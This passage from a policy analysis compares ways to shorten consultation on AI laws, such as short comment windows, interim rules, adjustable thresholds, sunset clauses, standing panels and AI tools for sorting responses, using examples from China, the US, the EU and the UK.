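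A law may also become more valuable as models become more capable, which makes the months lost at the start less important. If the benefit grew by 3% a month, doubling in about two years, the break-even would fall to about 25 months for the shorter delay and 41 for the longer one. Rapid progress therefore does not always strengthen the case for hurrying, but it does if it shortens the time in which a law can matter, or if developers are now forming habits that will be hard to change later, as Collingridge would expect.

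A legislature does not know which forecast is right, so it has to allow for both. It might consider T equally likely to be 18 months (mid-2028) or 160 months (spring 2040). With the original hazards and the same chance of passing in each case, the law would then remain unchanged for an average of 38 months without consultation, 47 after a three-month consultation and 42 after a 12-month one. If the hazard ratio is 0.87, the weak end of its interval, the three-month consultation is still slightly better than none, but the 12-month one is worse.

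These averages depend heavily on the long scenario, because it contains most of the months. A month of regulation may be worth more in the short scenario, where capabilities are growing faster. With the original hazards, a 12-month consultation becomes worse than none if a month in the short scenario is worth more than about 1.8 times as much as a month in the long one. For a three-month consultation, the threshold is about 11 times.

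## Ways to consult without a long delay

Three months of consultation does better than 12 in the break-even calculation, but a shorter process may also protect a law less. Governments have saved time in several ways, each of which sacrifices a different intended benefit of consultation: information for drafters, a wider coalition, perceived fairness and, for agency rules, a record that can withstand a court challenge.

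### A short comment window on a published draft

China took about three months to turn a public draft into the first binding rules aimed specifically at generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect on 15 August. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, contrast this with laws passed by China's national legislature, which can take several years.

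The text changed a good deal in that time. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compare the two versions, and Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* lists some of the requirements that disappeared:

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| AI that a company uses only internally | Unclear whether the rules apply | Exempt |
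| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not happen again | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Checking users' real names | Required | No such requirement |
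| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension, with no fines of the measures' own |

Some of these changes look like useful corrections, since no developer that trains on text from the internet could guarantee that all of it is accurate. Dropping the ban on profiling is harder to defend as a correction, because it helps companies at their users' expense. Sun and Zeng think that feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime influenced the final version, but they can only infer this. Some of the six agencies that joined the regulator are meant to promote industry, so bargaining inside the government may explain part of the softening. The final version was also stricter in places. For example, it explicitly covers foreign services that people in mainland China can use, and lets the regulator have them blocked.

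Nothing has replaced the "interim" measures in more than three years. Regulators have instead added separate rules on labelling AI-generated content (September 2025), ethics reviews (March 2026) and AI companions (July 2026), according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. China's legislature put a general AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

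Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on draft interim measures* records a comment window of the same length for the companion rules, from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. This time the regulator kept the fines. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. So a month of comments does not always lead to the same concessions.

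The survival of China's 2023 measures is weak evidence that short consultations make rules last. No opposition party can win an election there and repeal them, and regulators can enforce them more or less strictly without changing the text.

A one-month consultation collects most of the information a longer one would, because a company with lawyers can point out an unworkable clause in that time. California's expert group got useful corrections in three weeks. In the United States, 30 days is usually enough for the legal record, provided the agency answers the significant comments. The main drawback is unfairness, because a charity with one policy officer may not finish its analysis in time. A month also leaves little time for the bargaining that might bring opponents into a coalition.

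### Acting first and taking comments afterwards

A US agency can save more time by issuing an interim final rule and taking comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did with the diffusion rule on chip exports. The agency usually has to show "good cause", such as an emergency, for skipping the normal procedure, unless another statute allows it to. GAO reviewed the 116 major rules that agencies issued in this way, without a prior proposal, between January 2013 and January 2025, and found that almost half responded to the COVID-19 pandemic.

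Agencies nearly always asked for comments but often did not return to the rule:

- They requested comments on 115 of the 116 rules and received some on 109, ranging from a single comment to more than 120,000.
- They later issued a final version of 52 rules, and in 49 of those cases they documented how they had considered the comments.
- They never issued a final version of the other 64.

At least 57 rules therefore drew comments but had no final version in which the agency could answer them. Thirty of the 116 rules set up a pandemic loan programme for small businesses, and there was little reason to finalise those once the programme had closed. But an earlier GAO review found a less excusable case, an interim rule defining pre-existing conditions under the Affordable Care Act. According to Compliance Week, the rule drew 4,627 comments and the agency had not published a response to any of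 them.

The Department of Education revised a rule on cancelling the student loans of disabled borrowers in response to comments. GAO did not measure how much the text changed in the 52 rules that agencies finalised, so we don't know how often other agencies made similar changes.

Comments collected after a rule takes effect can still help it survive in court. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had begun as interim rules on exemptions from contraceptive coverage, because the interim versions had contained everything required of a proposal. An agency that never follows its interim rule with a final one lacks this protection, and a court that rejects its claim of good cause for skipping advance comment can set the rule aside.

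Agencies can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. GAO found 12 major ones over the same period, and agencies had to withdraw none of them. Eleven were energy standards issued under a statute that specifically allows the method. A direct final rule could suit a small correction to an AI rule, but it would not work for anything controversial, because a developer could stop it by filing an adverse comment.

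Acting first can produce better information than an ordinary consultation, because companies comment on a rule they are already trying to follow. But it loses most of the perceived fairness, because people asked after a decision have good reason to doubt that their answers matter. It also does little for the coalition. In April 2025 the president directed agencies by memorandum to repeal certain rules without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. If courts accept that approach, a government could remove a rule as quickly as its predecessor introduced it, as happened with the diffusion rule.

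### Fixed duties and adjustable thresholds

Legislators can settle a law's main duties themselves and let an agency update the details. This matters more for frontier AI statutes than for most laws because they use computing thresholds, which go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. An equally dangerous model would then fall far below California's threshold unless the state had updated it.

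The updating clauses in frontier AI laws give officials very different amounts of power:

| Law | Who can update it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | A new state body, from 2027 | Change the definition of a covered model |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, advised by the technology department | Amend the definitions after yearly recommendations |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Make rules to implement the act |
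| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Change the computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses, unless the Parliament or Council objects |

The clause in SB 1047 came from amendments that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed in 2024. SB 53 is the most restrictive of the four. The technology department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt them. A bill passed in September 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the advice would be a year old and could be out of date.

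The department also has to balance conflicting considerations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists them, including input from outsiders, simplicity, and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model. The last favours a computing threshold, because a developer can plan its computing in advance but learns what the model can do only after training. Yet California's expert group had criticised thresholds based on training compute alone.

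New York's office has more freedom. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says it can adopt rules "as needed". But the power to implement a statute may not include the power to change its definitions, so a developer might challenge a rule that lowered the threshold.

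The EU's procedure is a reasonable compromise. The Commission normally publishes a draft change for four weeks of feedback. After it adopts the change, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect about four to seven months after the draft, without reopening the rest of the Act.

Delegation to an agency preserves the information that consultation provides and, in the United States, the legal record, because the agency normally has to take comments on its rules. It can also leave intact the coalition that supports the main duties. But the legislature loses some control, and companies get a second chance to weaken the law, in a rulemaking process that few people follow. If an agency could raise a revenue threshold from $500 million to $1 billion, it could exempt several developers without removing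 any duty from the statute, and a study that counted only statutory amendments would miss the change.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date lets legislators act before they are sure that a law is right. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognised risks. Legislators can use what they learn from the first version when they decide on the next. An expiry date may also win over reluctant colleagues, who would be agreeing to a trial of a few years rather than a permanent law.

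The difficulty with a temporary law is that its supporters must assemble a majority again to renew it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until its opponents have the votes to repeal it. Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 without opponents having to pass a repeal. In an invented example, a law that expires every three years and has a 70% chance of renewal each time has a 49% chance of lasting beyond six years, compared with 89% for a permanent law with a 2% annual risk of repeal.

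Renewal also means another round of lobbying. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent only in 2015. Companies that wanted the credit had to keep lobbying for it, although they may have spent less on each extension than they would have on a permanent law. Renewing a frontier AI statute could be harder than passing it, because the developers would probably be richer by then and the people whom the law had protected from a disaster would not know it.

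Legislators can put an expiry date on a concession to industry rather than on a duty. Colorado's new AI law gives companies 60 days to correct most violations, but only until 2030. The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In both cases, stricter regulation becomes possible if legislators do nothing, so companies need a new majority to prevent it.

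A scheduled review is safer for the law because the text stays in force even if nobody acts on the findings. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. But a schedule does not prevent earlier changes, and the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus almost four years before that evaluation was due. Legislators can also ignore a review, as may happen with the annual recommendations from California's technology department.

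Both methods give officials better information, because officials can ask what happened instead of what might happen. They also make the process fairer, because a group that loses the first argument knows when it will get another hearing. An expiry date makes it easier to form the original coalition behind a law but harder to keep it together. Neither method helps much in defending a law in court.

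### Panels that already exist

Much of the time in an expert consultation is spent choosing people, checking them for conflicts of interest and arranging meetings. A standing panel has done this in advance. On 20 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech asked the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise their COVID-19 vaccine. The agency's permanent committee of outside vaccine experts met in public 20 days later, on 10 December, and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The agency authorised the vaccine the next day.

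The EU AI Act provides for a similar body, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Such a panel could also comment within weeks on a proposed threshold or reporting duty. It would be harder to fill than a vaccine committee, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that develop them.

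Panels only advise, and governments can disregard or replace them. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration approved an Alzheimer's drug after its expert panel voted almost unanimously that the evidence was inadequate. In June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on who should receive vaccines. A panel would be harder to ignore if its members had fixed terms and officials had to answer its advice in writing.

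Standing panels of ordinary citizens are rarer. Since 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, which chooses topics for larger assemblies of citizens selected by lot. Politicians have to respond to the assemblies' recommendations. Each assembly still needs several weekends, so this arrangement does not yet provide quick answers. A government could keep a group of citizens already briefed on AI and consult them at short notice, but after a few years they might think more like specialists than like the public.

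An expert panel still provides technical information, and it can add to the legal record if it meets in public. A citizens' panel does more to make the process seem fair. Neither builds much of a coalition, because the members cannot commit a company, a union or a campaign group to supporting the result.

### AI tools that sort responses

The UK government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to help officials read large numbers of responses. It first groups the answers to each question into draft themes. Officials edit and approve the themes, and a language model then assigns each answer to one or more of them.

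The evaluations use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, and a reviewer thinks A, B and C all apply. Both themes Consult assigned are right, so its precision is 1, but it found only two of the three, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 0.8.

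The results come from Incubator for AI's *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026), Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) and the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*:

| Consultation | Size | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures in Scotland | About 2,000 responses | 0.76 | Not measured |
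| Review of the water industry | More than 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers checked | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The comparison in the last row is biased in Consult's favor because both reviewers started from Consult's themes and changed them where they disagreed with them. If each had independently changed a fifth of the answers in their own way, each would have agreed with Consult 80% of the time but with the other reviewer only 64% of the time. The scores therefore do not show that Consult is better than a person working from scratch.

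The tool still seems accurate enough to show officials which themes are common. In the benefits consultation, correcting its work moved the average theme by only half a place in the rankings. The evaluation also found no sign that the tool did worse with answers from disabled people.

Manual analysis can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. They can't have checked everything, because 22 hours is enough for only about 4,200 answers at 19 seconds each, the median in the benefits evaluation. The incubator is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

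These scores measure how well a tool sorts answers into an agreed list of themes, but drawing up that list also takes judgement. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four averaged 93% to 96% accuracy at telling support from opposition. But when the models named the themes themselves, they produced very different lists. The average number of themes ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another. Some of the differences between the lists were only in wording. The deepest disagreements disappeared when the models used a list of 17 categories written by experts, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid them.

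This matters most for the legal record, because a ranking of common themes could bury a significant objection that only one person raised. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and sending officials the comments on which the models disagree. That should catch some unusual arguments, but it would miss one that every model misreads in the same way. People would also need to read the longest technical submissions in full, as the water review's staff did with responses from major stakeholders.

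With that safeguard, AI sorting keeps most of the information and could help officials handle a very large number of AI-written comments. People may see the process as less fair if they feel that nobody read what they wrote, and AI sorting does nothing to build a coalition.

A tool like Consult would save little time on most frontier AI laws, because few people respond to technical consultations. One official spending 20 minutes on each response could read the 60 or so responses to California's draft report in about 20 hours. The more than 11,500 responses to the UK's copyright consultation would take over 3,800 hours, so the tool could have saved months of work, though ministers would still have had to choose between the AI developers and the musicians.
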